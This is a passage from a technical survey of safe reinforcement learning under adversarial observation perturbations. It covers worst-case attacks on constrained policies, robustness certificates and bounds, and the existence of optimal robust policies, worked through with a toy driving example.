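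The policy must also be optimal. A driver who goes fast with probability 0.1 after seeing N and 0.15 after seeing W has a reward of 1.25 and a cost of 0.5. Under total confusion, the reward-maximising attack raises the reward to 1.5 and the cost to 0.75, which is still within budget.

For the same reason, staying within budget under the reward-maximising attack is a weaker guarantee than staying within budget under the cost-maximising one. If a policy's cost stays within κ under the reward-maximising attack, no allowed attack can raise its reward above that of π*. Liu and colleagues call such a policy non-tempting under attack. It may still exceed the budget under an attack that raises the cost without raising the reward, as with the swerving driver.

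### Policies with memory

If the agent remembers past observations, the adversary can no longer predict the agent's reaction from the true state alone. McMahan and colleagues therefore add the agent's memory m to the state of the adversary's MDP. In state (s, m), the adversary shows the observation o, and the agent draws an action from π(·|m,o) and updates its memory with what it saw and did. The Bellman operator, the contraction proof and value iteration carry over with (s, m) in place of s. The best attack is again deterministic and stationary, but it depends on m as well as s, so the adversary must track the agent's memory.

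For example, suppose a driver remembers only the previous observation, which is initially set to N. The driver goes fast on seeing W with N in memory, and otherwise drives slowly. Without an attack, this driver never speeds on narrow road, so the cost is 0. Under total confusion, the best attack shows W whenever the road is narrow and N is in memory. It shows N at all other times, so that N is in memory at the next step.

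Let A be the worst-case cost when the memory is N, before the next stretch of road is known. After each deception the adversary needs one step to reset the memory, so

A = 0.5 (1 + 0.9 × 0.9A) + 0.5 × 0.9A, and A = 0.5/0.145 ≈ 3.45.

An adversary that looks only at the road causes a lower cost. Its best rule is to show W on narrow road and N on wide road, which deceives the driver only when a narrow stretch comes first or follows a wide one, for a cost of 0.5 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.75. Always showing W, the reward-maximising attack on the earlier driver, causes a cost of only 0.5 because this driver slows down after the first W.

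The number of states in the enlarged MDP is the number of true states times the number of possible memories. An agent that remembers its last k observations, each with n possible values, has n^k possible memories. With ten values and six remembered observations, the enlarged MDP has a million states for every true state. A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a vector of real numbers, so exact enumeration is impossible. McMahan and colleagues' method takes time polynomial in the size of the policy, but only if the policy is written out as a full table from histories to actions.

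### Attacking a neural policy

With continuous observations, B(s) contains infinitely many points, and it is no longer practical to apply the Bellman operator in every state. Liu and colleagues use a cost critic instead. This is a neural network trained to estimate Q_c(s,a), the expected discounted cost of taking action a in s and following π afterwards. In each state, their attack looks for the observation that maximises the critic's estimate:

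ν(s) = the o in B(s) that maximises Σ_a π(a|o) Q_c(s,a).

The search starts at the true state, follows the gradient of the critic through the policy network, and projects the result back into B(s) whenever it falls outside. It can take up to 200 steps but usually converges within a few, in under 10 milliseconds. Only the policy receives the false state. The critic receives the true one, partly because it may be unreliable in states it has not seen. The reward-maximising version uses a reward critic in the same way.

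This critic assumes that the agent takes one action and then acts without an attack, so it underrates a deception that does harm only when followed by another. Suppose a driver reaches a fork. If the driver sees it correctly, the driver takes the main road, which costs 0.1, and the drive ends. If the adversary falsifies the fork, the driver takes a side road, which costs nothing but leads to a barrier one step later. Stopping at the barrier costs nothing, but driving into it because the adversary has hidden it costs 1.

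The critic's values are 0.1 for the main road and 0 for the side road, because they are computed for a driver who sees the barrier. The critic-based attack therefore leaves the observation at the fork unchanged, and the drive has a cost of 0.1. The best attack falsifies the observation at the fork and hides the barrier, which gives a discounted cost of 0.9.

The critic-based attack is one round of policy iteration for the adversary, starting from the truthful attack. If the critic is exact and s belongs to B(s), this round cannot lower the cost. In a finite problem, further rounds reach the worst case if each uses a critic for the newly attacked policy. At the fork, the second round is enough. But a critic trained only on drives under the first attack would have no data on the barrier, because the driver never reaches it under that attack.

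Liu and colleagues use the critic formula in their proof that the cost-maximising attack satisfies the Bellman equation. This step is valid only if the critic evaluates the policy under that same attack. However, they train the critic on next actions chosen by the unattacked policy, so the attack in their experiments is not the one in the theorem. The experimental attack is weakened further by critic errors and by gradient searches that stop at a local maximum.

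The experiments also suggest that the "cost-maximising" attack falls short of the worst case. In one task with a simulated four-legged robot, it caused an average cost of about 66, while the reward-maximising attack caused about 121. An exact cost-maximising attack would cause at least as high a cost as any other attack. Part of the gap might arise because the reported costs are undiscounted, while the critics use discounted ones.

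The expected cost under any allowed attack is a lower bound on the worst-case cost. If it exceeds κ, the policy is not robustly feasible. If it is below κ, the policy may still be infeasible, and only an upper bound can rule that out. The designer should measure the cost by running the policy under attack rather than rely on the critic's estimate, which can be too high or too low. After comparing several attacks, the designer should measure the strongest one again on fresh runs, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high.

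There are two ways to get closer to the worst case. One, used by Xu and colleagues, is to train a critic on the attacked cost. For a deterministic policy, choosing the worst observation in B(s) is equivalent to choosing the worst action that some observation in B(s) would trigger, so their Bellman operator maximizes over those actions. This corrects the mistake at the fork, though a trained network only approximates the operator's fixed point.

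The other way is to train the adversary by reinforcement learning, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The adversary treats the agent as part of its environment and needs no access to the agent's network. It can learn sequences of deceptions. It made two simulated robots reverse direction, whereas an earlier attack had only made them stall. Training may not find the best attack, so this method also gives a lower bound on the worst-case cost.

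### The largest error a policy tolerates

A designer often knows the policy and the budget but not how large the sensor errors will be, so it is more useful to find the largest ε at which the policy stays within budget. Increasing ε never removes an observation from any set B(s), so the adversary keeps all its options and the worst-case cost cannot fall. The largest ε can therefore be found by bisection, which tests the midpoint of an interval, keeps the upper half if the policy passes and the lower half if it fails, and repeats. Each test solves the adversary's MDP once.

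Suppose that narrow road is 3 metres wide and wide road 5 metres, and that a sensor reports the width with an error of up to ε metres. A cautious driver goes fast with probability (w − 3)/2 if the reported width w is between 3 and 5, never if it is lower, and always if it is higher. Without errors, the reward is 5 and the cost 0. The worst attack reports 3 + ε on narrow road, so for ε up to 2 the worst-case cost is 5 × ε/2 = 2.5ε. This stays within the budget of 1 for errors of up to 0.4 metres. A bisection search for this limit between 0 and 2 finds that the worst-case cost exceeds the budget at ε = 1 and 0.5 but not at 0.25 and 0.375. Ten tests locate the limit to within 2 millimetres.

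The policy that is optimal without attacks often tolerates no error, because its cost already equals κ. If this driver went fast with probability 0.2 at a reading of 3 metres and more often at higher readings, any positive ε would push the worst-case cost above κ.

With finitely many states and observations, the worst-case cost changes only at values of ε that equal a distance between a state and an observation, so bisection over the sorted list of these distances is exact. On the original road, with N at 0 and W at 1, the policy that is optimal without attacks has a worst-case cost of 1 for every ε below 1 and 5 for every ε from 1 onwards.

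All this assumes an exact test. With a critic-based attack, only failures are certain, since the policy may pass because the search missed a stronger attack. Bisection can then overstate the tolerance.

### Errors in observation probabilities

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) solve the tolerance problem for a different kind of error in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*. They start from a partially observable MDP, whose model gives the probability of each observation given the true state and the last action. Each of these probabilities may be wrong by up to δ. They find the largest δ at which the policy's expected reward falls by no more than a chosen amount Δ. If the reward is minus the cost and Δ = κ − V_c(π), this is the largest δ at which the policy stays within budget.

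Suppose the road sensor is wrong 5% of the time, and the driver goes fast when it reads W and slowly when it reads N. The expected cost is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. If the error rate on a narrow road rises by δ, the cost becomes 0.25 + 5δ. This reaches the budget of 1 at δ = 0.15, which is an error rate of 20%.

Kraske and colleagues distinguish a fixed ("sticky") adversary, which chooses a single table of wrong probabilities for the whole run, from a history-dependent ("non-sticky") one, which can change the probabilities in response to everything that has happened. The history-dependent adversary has more options, so a policy never tolerates a larger δ against it than against the fixed one.

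The history-dependent problem is nevertheless easier. Its policies are finite-state controllers, which have a limited number of memory nodes. Each node prescribes an action, and each observation determines the next node. Kraske and colleagues prove that the adversary needs to know only the current node, not the full history, just as an adversary in an SA-CMDP needs only the true state and the agent's memory. They alternate state transitions and observations in a Markov chain, so the adversary can change the observation probabilities without changing the transition probabilities. Each observation probability can vary within an interval, and the worst case can be found in polynomial time.

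The fixed adversary must use the same probabilities at every node, so its choices at different nodes cannot be made separately. No algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, and the known upper bound on the running time is exponential in the number of unknown probabilities.

Both versions use bisection over δ. Unlike standard bisection, the search continues upwards when a midpoint uses up the allowed loss exactly, because a larger δ may also be acceptable. The search always returns a value that passed the test. It takes about 24 rounds at the precision of 10^−7 used in most of the experiments.

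A rover on sand shows how the two adversaries differ. The rover can cross sand that is large-grained and smooth or small-grained and angular, but gets stuck in the other two kinds. Its controller measures size first and then texture, so the same texture reading can send it forward or back, depending on the size reading. On large, angular sand, a history-dependent adversary can make "smooth" more likely after a "large" reading and "angular" more likely after a "small" one, so that the rover is more likely to drive into the sand in either case. The fixed adversary has to favour the same texture reading in both cases. With δ = 0.1, the worst-case value is 0.8466 against the history-dependent adversary and 0.8521 against the fixed one. If a 10% loss is acceptable, the tolerated δ is 0.1006 for the history-dependent adversary and 0.1078 for the fixed one.

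The gap was even smaller in the standard benchmarks. Kraske and colleagues computed the tolerated δ against the history-dependent adversary for three problems, then drew at least 100,000 fixed tables at random from the extremes of the allowed range. The worst of these tables did as much damage as the history-dependent adversary, so almost nothing is lost by using the faster method on such problems.

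| Problem | Time, history-dependent | Time, fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rock sampling, 7 × 7 grid | 351 s | 12,487 s |
| Rock sampling, 8 × 8 grid | 1,844 s | not reported |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 0.006 s | 277 s |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 0.013 s | out of memory |

In the rock-sampling problem, a rover decides which rocks to visit, and in the tiger problem, an agent listens at two doors to find out which hides a tiger. The 8 × 8 grid leads to a Markov chain with about 1.5 million states. The times are only roughly comparable because the fixed version covers 35 steps, while the history-dependent version of rock sampling has no time limit. The fixed version's times also leave out some overhead.

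The tolerated δ also varies greatly between problems. For a 5% loss of value, it is 0.003 in the tiger problem and 0.14 in rock sampling on a 5 × 5 grid. It can differ even between policies with the same performance. Kraske and colleagues compare two inspection policies for factory parts, one designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and the other for a machine with about 90%. Both let through about one faulty part in 100, but the second policy tolerates much more measurement error.

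The method does not carry over directly to an SA-CMDP because it assumes that an observation with probability zero keeps probability zero. If the road sensor is perfect in the original model, the probability of reading W on narrow road stays at zero for every δ. The driver's computed tolerance would then be δ = 1, the largest possible value, although an adversary that shows W on narrow road makes the driver exceed the budget. To include this adversary, the designer must give every observation in B(s) a small positive probability in the original model. The history-dependent adversary can then show any observation in B(s) at will when δ = 1 and the altered probabilities have no minimum.

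## Bounding the worst-case cost without solving for the attack

Attacks on a neural policy give only lower bounds on its worst-case cost, so showing that the policy is robustly feasible requires an upper bound. We can derive one from how much errors in the policy's observations change its actions. General formulas for this bound are easy to evaluate but very loose. Certificates, which are guarantees computed for a particular network, can be tighter but require more assumptions.

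### One false observation

Suppose the adversary shows o in state s once and then leaves the agent alone. If Q_c(s,a) is, as before, the cost of taking a in s and then following π without an attack, the false observation raises the expected cost by

g(s,o) = Σ_a ( π(a|o) − π(a|s) ) Q_c(s,a).

The total variation distance D(s,o) between the two action distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. At worst, all of it moves from the cheapest action to the most expensive one, so

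g(s,o) ≤ D(s,o) × ( max_a Q_c(s,a) − min_a Q_c(s,a) ).

The term in brackets is the spread of the cost action-values. In the road example with total confusion, the driver who is optimal without attacks goes fast with probability 0.2 on seeing N and always on seeing W, so D = 0.8. On narrow road, going fast costs 1 more than going slowly and changes nothing later, so the spread is 1 and the bound is 0.8, which is exact. On wide road, the spread is 0.

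Liu and colleagues prove a cruder bound:

g(s,o) ≤ 2LεC_m ( p_s + γ/(1−γ) ).

Here C_m is the highest possible cost of a step, and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of moving from s into an unsafe state, meaning one that is costly to enter. The constant L measures the policy's smoothness. D(s,o) is at most L times the distance between s and o, so it is at most Lε when o is within ε of s.

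The proof replaces the differences π(a|o) − π(a|s) with their absolute values, which sum to 2D, and replaces every Q_c with an upper limit. That limit is the sum of p_s C_m, which bounds the expected cost of the current step, and γC_m/(1−γ), which bounds all later costs. The factor 2 is unnecessary. Since costs are non-negative, the spread of Q_c is at most its largest value, so D times the largest Q_c is already a valid bound. Replacing the spread with the upper limit loosens the bound more than the factor 2 does, because the limit also counts future costs that the agent would incur whatever it did now.

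On the narrow road, driving fast always has a cost, so the hazard probability p_s is 1. With 0.8 in place of Lε, the formula gives 2 × 0.8 × (1 + 9) = 16, which is twenty times the actual increase.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the p_s term that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but at γ = 0.99, reducing p_s from 1 to 0 lowers the bound by only 1%, because the other term assumes the maximum cost at every later step.

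### Whole episodes

To extend the bound to attacks at every step, compare an adversary who stops after n steps with one who stops after n + 1. The extra step adds γ^n times the expected value of g in the state reached by then. Summing over all steps gives

V_c(π∘ν) − V_c(π) = Σ_t γ^t E[ g(s_t, ν(s_t)) ],

where the states s_t are those the agent visits under attack. This is the performance-difference identity, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state in an equivalent form. The weights γ^t sum to 1/(1−γ), so the cost increase is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest value of D(s,o) × spread(s) over all states and permitted observations.

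In the road example, the bound is 10 × 0.8 × 1 = 8. The actual increase is 4, from 1 to 5, because only half the road is narrow. If the whole road were narrow and the adversary could still show W, the increase would be exactly 8.

Liu and colleagues' episodic bound, for a policy that is within budget without an attack, is

V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ + 2LεC_m ( 1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)² ) ( max_s p_s + γ/(1−γ) ).

Liu and colleagues derive their bound from a corollary by Achiam and colleagues, which averages over the states that the unattacked policy visits and adds a correction because the attack changes which states the agent visits. Achiam and colleagues needed this form for training, where the algorithm has data from the current policy and must predict the cost of a new one. Liu and colleagues take a maximum over all states, so it does not matter which states the agent visits, and the identity gives their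 result without the correction term 4γLε/(1−γ)².

The constant 4 is also twice as large as it needs to be. The corollary's correction contains 2γD/(1−γ)², and both papers define D with the factor one half, so D ≤ Lε and the numerator is at most 2γLε. The published bound is still valid because a larger constant only loosens it. A multi-agent version in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) has 2 instead of 4.

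A designer should also replace κ on the right-hand side with the policy's own attack-free cost V_c(π), which the proof allows. With κ, the bound can never fall below the budget, so it limits the size of a violation but cannot rule one out.

### Testing the bounds with numbers

On the road, the episodic formula allows an increase of about 4,768, although the total cost cannot exceed 10. The second test uses γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 and a hazard probability of 0.1. The total cost cannot exceed 100, and the formula passes this trivial limit once Lε exceeds about 0.0025, so it gives no information about a policy that shifts more than about 0.25% of its action probability in response to a false observation.

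A different argument gives a bound that never exceeds the trivial limit. Let x be the largest value of D(s,o), and imagine an attacked run and an unattacked run from the same starting state. Their random draws can be paired so that, while the two runs agree, the next actions differ with probability at most x. Until the first difference, both runs have the same cost. After it, the attacked run costs at most C_m more per step. Summing over time gives

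cost increase ≤ C_m x / ( (1−γ)(1−γ+γx) ).

| Bound on the cost increase | Road, x = 0.8 | γ = 0.99, x = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic formula as published | 4,768 | 98.6 |
| With 2 in place of 4 | 2,464 | 74.1 |
| Without the correction term | 160 | 49.6 |
| Also without the leading factor 2 | 80 | 24.8 |
| Paired runs | 9.8 | 20.0 |
| Spread-based | 8 | depends on the task |
| Trivial limit | 10 | 100 |

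The paired-run bound is the lowest possible bound that uses only x, γ and C_m, because a task in which the first wrong action leads to the maximum cost for ever reaches it exactly. Suppose a policy has no cost without an attack and a budget of 1. At γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees that the policy is robustly feasible only if x is at most about 0.0001. If the designer also knows that a wrong action has no lasting effect, so that the spread is at most 1, then x can be as large as 0.01.

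Liu and colleagues call their bounds tight because the one-step bound is 0 and the episodic bound is κ when ε or L is 0, so that an attack has no effect. Achiam and colleagues use the word in the same sense, since their bounds equal zero when the two policies are identical. This is weaker than the usual sense, in which some problem reaches the bound, because multiplying the terms that depend on ε and L by a thousand would leave these values unchanged. Even when an attack has no effect, the episodic bound is exact only for a policy that already uses its whole budget.

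Zhu and colleagues study teams in which the adversary falsifies the observations of m agents. Their one-step bound grows with m², so they suggest that compromising more agents may do more harm than enlarging the perturbation. But their assumptions also give a bound proportional to m, because if the adversary corrupts the agents one at a time, each adds at most Lε times the largest effect that a single agent's action can have. Their experiments do not show quadratic growth either. In a task with simulated robot hands, their cost-directed attack on one type of policy raised the average cost from 0 to 8.3, 10.7 and 21.4 with one, two and three compromised agents.

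### The corresponding bound for reward

Zhang and colleagues had earlier bounded the loss of reward. For every starting state, the worst attack lowers the expected reward by at most αx, where

α = 2 ( 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ) max |r|.

On the road, α is 182, so the bound is 145.6. The largest actual loss is 4.4, which occurs when the drive starts on wide road and the adversary always shows N. Setting the reward to minus the cost turns the result into a bound on the cost increase. This bound is far lower than Liu and colleagues' 4,768 but still above the trivial limit.

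The constant is slightly too small when rewards can be both positive and negative. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it stays in place and −1 per step from the moment it leaves. It never leaves without an attack, but under attack a false observation makes it leave with probability 0.01 at each step. At γ = 0.9 its value falls from 10 to about 8.165, a loss of 1.835, but the theorem's bound is 1.82. The performance-difference identity gives the constant 2 max|r|/(1−γ)², which is 200 here instead of 182. If all rewards have the same sign, as costs do, the published constant is large enough.

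### Making a policy smooth

In a finite problem, the designer can compute D(s,o) for every permitted pair, so they do not need L. With continuous observations, searching for the observation that changes the policy most gives only a lower bound on x. An upper bound requires a method that encloses all possible outputs of the network.

Zhang and colleagues encourage smoothness during training by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action distributions at s and at nearby observations. This works because D is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the policy draws a one-dimensional action from a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation σ, and the false observation moves its mean by d, then D is at most d/(2σ). D therefore stays within 0.0025 if the mean moves by no more than 0.5% of σ.

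A policy can therefore become smoother in this sense by acting more randomly. A deterministic policy has D = 1 whenever its action changes, however slightly. If a robot trains with random actions but uses the mean action in operation, the total-variation bounds are no longer useful for it. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reports that, for deterministic policies, SR2L instead penalises the squared distance between neighbouring actions. A bound for such a policy must also limit how fast the cost changes with the action.

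Neither penalty provides a guarantee, because training lowers it on the states the agent visits, while the bounds depend on the maximum over all states.

Making a policy smoother usually lowers its reward. A driver who goes fast with probability 0.2 on seeing N and 0.2 + x on seeing W earns 2 + 5x without an attack, and has a worst-case cost of 1 + 5x under total confusion. Reducing x from 0.8 to 0 lowers the worst-case cost from 5 to the budget of 1, but it also lowers the reward without an attack from 6 to 2.

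The losses were smaller in Liu and colleagues' robot simulations. Compared with ordinary training, a version of Zhang and colleagues' penalty lowered the reward without an attack by 15% in one drone task, by 5% in one car task and by less than 3% in three others. In the sixth task the reward rose by 6%, well within the variation between runs. But most of these policies still violated their limits under attack, so guaranteeing that a policy stays within its limits would lower the reward by more than these figures.

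### Checking every action an adversary can trigger

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* presents TASC, an algorithm that works with a particular network instead of a smoothness constant. The policy has two parts: one network estimates the state from a camera image, and another chooses an action from the estimate. TASC looks for the largest ε at which no sequence of false images can lead to an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps:

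1. Start from a known state with a small ε.
2. Use a network-verification tool to enclose all the state estimates that images within ε could produce.
3. Enclose the second network's score for each action over all these estimates, and keep every action that could come out on top.
4. Simulate each remaining action and repeat from the state it leads to, which builds a tree of possible futures.
5. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, certify this ε and try the next larger one. Otherwise, return the last ε that passed.

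The environment must be deterministic, and the designer needs a simulator that can try any action from any state and recognise unsafe states. If step 3 never omits an action that the adversary can trigger, the result is sound, meaning that the true tolerance is at least the certified ε. The true tolerance may be larger because the enclosures can include actions that no permitted image would trigger. If step 3 finds exactly the actions that the adversary can trigger, the certified ε is below the true tolerance by at most the gap between successive values of ε.

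The test problems were three simulated driving scenarios with horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. TASC needed to explore less than 5% of the full tree at 5 steps, less than 0.01% at 10 and less than 0.001% at 15. Policies with no adversarial training, or with a standard form of it, received no meaningful certificates. Training that also made the state estimates robust gave better certificates. The perturbations used in training were between 1/255 and 3/255, or one to three brightness levels of a pixel.

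TASC certifies that the agent avoids unsafe states for a limited time, so the long-run cost may still exceed its budget. If costs arise only in unsafe states, the discounted cost under a 15-step certificate can be as high as γ^15 C_m/(1−γ). With C_m = 1, this is about 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and 86 at γ = 0.99.

The same enclosures could certify cumulative cost. If Xu and colleagues' worst-case Bellman operator maximised over a set guaranteed to contain every action an attack can trigger, its exact fixed point would be an upper bound on the worst-case cost of a deterministic policy.

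For example, suppose a driver on the road with widths of 3 and 5 metres goes fast only if the reported width is above 4. The worst-case cost is 0 for any sensor error below 1 metre. A verification tool that can rule out going fast on narrow road only for errors up to 0.8 metres would certify a cost of 0 up to that point. At 0.9 metres it would have to allow for both actions, and the certified cost would jump to 5.

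### Certificates based on added noise

Another approach needs no analysis of the network's interior. The agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the policy uses it. A small false shift is then hard to distinguish from the noise. If an action has probability p without an attack, a shift of length at most ε can raise its probability to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ ),

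where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This holds for any network.

If the driver with the 4-metre threshold adds noise with σ = 0.5 metres, the probability of going fast on a narrow road is 2.3% without an attack. The worst-case cost is then at most 5Φ(−2 + 2ε), which stays within the budget of 1 for errors ε up to 0.58 metres. Without noise, the same driver stays within the budget for any error below 1 metre, so the noise makes this policy less robust. Adding noise is useful when the policy is a network whose threshold nobody can read directly.

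The same formula applies to whole episodes if the adversary has a total perturbation budget τ, measured as the square root of the summed squared shifts. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses it to bound the probability of reaching each level of return, then combines these bounds into a lower bound on expected return. Reversing the inequalities would give an upper bound on cost. For example, if a smoothed policy crashes in 1 of every 1,000 drives without an attack, an adversary with τ = σ can raise the crash probability to at most 1.8%.

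An SA-CMDP usually limits each perturbation separately. An adversary who can make a shift of length ε at each of T steps has a total budget of τ = ε√T, which is 10ε for 100 steps. The 1.8% guarantee would then require added noise ten times as large as the sensor error. Over an infinite horizon the total budget is unlimited, so the designer has to cut off the episode and add the largest possible cost of the remaining steps to the bound.

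Li and colleagues extend this kind of certificate to risk-averse objectives. For a return X, they bound the exponential utility

(1/β) log E[ exp(βX) ], with β < 0,

which is approximately the mean of X plus β/2 times its variance. They consider every distribution over whole episodes that is close enough to the attack-free one, which includes all the distributions the adversary can produce. They then solve a convex problem with only two variables to find the worst one. The calculation uses samples from attack-free runs and allows for sampling error at the 99% confidence level.

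They assume that the adversary uses its whole budget on the first observation. They say that *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* showed that any adversary can be reduced to this case when the noise is normally distributed.

CAMP and the method of Li and colleagues certify reward without a separate cost budget. But if X is minus the total cost, Li and colleagues' certificate becomes an upper bound C* on a risk-averse measure of cost. The expected cost under attack is then at most C*, and the probability that a single run's total cost is z or more is at most exp(−|β|(z − C*)).

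Such certificates weaken quickly as the perturbation grows. In Li and colleagues' spacecraft-landing task, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and they test budgets up to 1. By their formula, a budget of 0.1 allows a total variation distance of 0.68 between attacked and attack-free episodes. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified reward, especially for larger budgets, but too much risk aversion made the policies overly cautious and lowered the certified reward again.

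## Whether an optimal robust policy exists and what form it takes

The methods so far compute or bound the worst-case cost of a given policy. Choosing the best policy also requires knowing whether one exists, which is guaranteed in a finite ordinary MDP. In an SA-CMDP, there may be no stationary policy that is best from every starting state at once. For a given starting distribution, however, a finite SA-CMDP has an optimal robust stationary policy whenever it has a robustly feasible one.

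### Best from every state

In an ordinary MDP, a single policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. Zhang and colleagues defined an optimal policy for the SA-MDP in the same way, but using worst-case reward, and found a three-state example that has no optimal policy.

The example has no budget and a discount factor of 0.99, and the adversary can show any of the states S1, S2 and S3 at any time. Action A1 stays in the current state. Action A2 moves from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 for taking A2 in S1 and for taking A1 in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. (The transition table printed in the paper's appendix is different, but it does not match the values in the text, which these transitions reproduce.)

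Without an attack, the best policy leaves S1 at once, stays in S2 or S3, and earns 100 from every state. An adversary who shows S2 when the state is S1, and S1 otherwise, makes this policy choose the wrong action every time.

| Policy | Worst case from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always A2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
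| A1 with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A1 with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The last four policies ignore the observation, so no attack affects them. No policy is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2, because "always A1" does, and that requires a reward of 1 at every step. The agent must then take A1 in S2 with probability 1. Since the adversary can show any observation there, the policy must take A1 after every observation, which makes it "always A1". But that policy earns 0 from S1, where the others in the lower part of the table earn at least 33.7.

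The example also shows that randomising can help even without a budget. Of the eight deterministic stationary policies, six take A1 after some observations and A2 after others, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong action and keep their value at 0. The other two always take the same action, and each does worse than the fifty-fifty policy from at least one of the three states.

In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) found the same conflict in a game with two states and two agents, each with its own adversary. The agents earn a shared reward for choosing the same action in the first state and different actions in the second. If they always choose different actions, they earn 100 from the second state and 0 from the first, while choosing at random earns them 50 from each.

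Han and colleagues also explain why the usual dynamic programming argument fails. Each true state, considered separately, has an equilibrium in which no agent or adversary can do better by changing strategy alone. In an ordinary game, one can combine the equilibrium strategies for each state into one policy. Here that may be impossible, because the agents choose actions based on their observations, and two states with the same observation may require different actions.

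In the three-state example, a recursion that picks the best policy separately for each true state would use "always A2" in S1 and "always A1" in S2 and S3. It would return a value of 100 for every state, as if there were no adversary, but the best value any stationary policy can guarantee from S1 is about 60.7. Bellman's equation therefore solves the problem of the adversary, who sees the true state, but not that of the agent.

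Even without an adversary, a budget makes the best policy depend on the starting state. In the road example, a driver who goes fast on narrow stretches with probability p_N has an expected cost of 5.5 p_N when starting on N and 4.5 p_N when starting on W. With a budget of 1, the best choice is p_N = 0.182 when starting on N and 0.222 when starting on W. A driver who started on N and used 0.222 would have an expected cost of 1.22, which is over the budget. Liu and colleagues therefore define both feasibility and optimality for a given starting distribution.

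### Best for a given starting distribution

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the classical definition of optimality is probably unsuitable for SA-MDPs. Han and colleagues replace it with the worst-case value averaged over the starting distribution, so the probability of each starting state determines how much its value counts. They prove that some policy maximises this average in every problem with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem covers teams of agents with a common reward, and a team of one gives the SA-MDP. It has no cost budget, but a short argument adds one:

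1. A stationary policy is a table of action probabilities, one row for each observation. The set of all such tables is closed and bounded.
2. For a fixed attack ν, small changes in the table cause small changes in V_r(π∘ν) and V_c(π∘ν), so both are continuous functions of the policy.
3. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic stationary attacks, and one of them is always the worst. The worst-case cost is therefore the maximum of finitely many continuous functions, which is continuous. The worst-case reward is continuous for the same reason.
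4. The robustly feasible policies are those whose worst-case cost is at most κ. Because the worst-case cost is continuous, they form a closed set.
5. If this set is not empty, the worst-case reward has a maximum on it, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set always does.

Han and colleagues need a longer proof because they allow random attacks, of which there are infinitely many. They show that the sum of discounted rewards converges uniformly, which makes it continuous in both the policy and the attack.

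The five steps also work when the objective is attack-free reward. They can fail for the single-attack objective, which measures the reward under the attack that maximises cost. When two observations become equally costly, that attack can switch from one to the other, which can make the reward jump.

For example, suppose the adversary can only cause missed alarms, and the driver has a third action, overtaking, which earns 2 on wide road but earns nothing and costs 1 on narrow road. The driver goes fast with probability 0.2 on seeing N, overtakes with probability y on seeing W, and otherwise drives slowly. As long as y is below 0.2, showing N on narrow road leads to the highest cost, and the reward is 1 + 10y, which approaches 3 as y approaches 0.2. At y = 0.2 the two observations are equally costly, and an adversary that breaks the tie by showing W reduces the reward to 2. No policy reaches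 3, so this objective has no optimum. An optimum would exist if the adversary always broke ties in the driver's favour.

When observations are continuous, the set of all policies is too large for the argument to apply. The argument still applies to neural network policies whose parameters have fixed upper and lower limits, provided that a small change in the parameters changes the action probabilities only slightly at all observations at once.

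The condition that some policy is robustly feasible matters because the adversary can make an otherwise easy budget impossible to meet. Suppose a driver must choose between a left and a right track at every step. One track is rough and gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while the other gives no reward and no cost. The rough track is equally likely to be on the left or the right. With accurate observations, the driver can avoid it and keep the cost at 0. If the adversary can swap the two observations, it can always show the same one, and the driver then takes the rough track half the time under any policy. The cost is then 5, so no policy is robustly feasible if the budget is below 5.

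### When one observation is possible in every state

Under total confusion, a designer who wants the highest worst-case reward can ignore the observations. For any stationary policy π and observation o, let π_o be the constant policy with action probabilities π(·|o). One attack on π is to show o in every state, which makes π behave like π_o. Since no attack affects π_o, its worst-case reward is at least as high as that of π, and its worst-case cost is no higher.

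This argument applies from every starting state, so the designer can restrict the search to constant policies whatever the starting distribution. It also requires only one observation that the adversary can show in every state, not total confusion. An attacker who could only black out a camera, but could do so at any time, would meet this condition.

In the three-state example, the result leaves only the probability of taking A1 to choose. If the agent starts in S1, the best probability is about 0.9. If it starts in each state with probability 1/3, a constant policy that takes A1 with probability q earns 100(1 + q)/3. This is largest at q = 1, so the best stationary policy in this case is the deterministic one that always takes A1, which earns 66.7.

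The result does not hold for attack-free reward. If the three-state example had no costs, every policy would be robustly feasible. The best attack-free reward would then be 100, which the agent can reach only by using its observations. A constant policy earns at most 66.7 from the uniform initial state distribution.

### The road example solved

In each version of the road example, the adversary can show at least one observation on both kinds of road, so a constant policy achieves the highest worst-case reward. A driver who goes fast with probability p, whatever the observation, has a reward of 10p and a cost of 5p. The budget of 1 limits p to 0.2, so the highest worst-case reward is 2.

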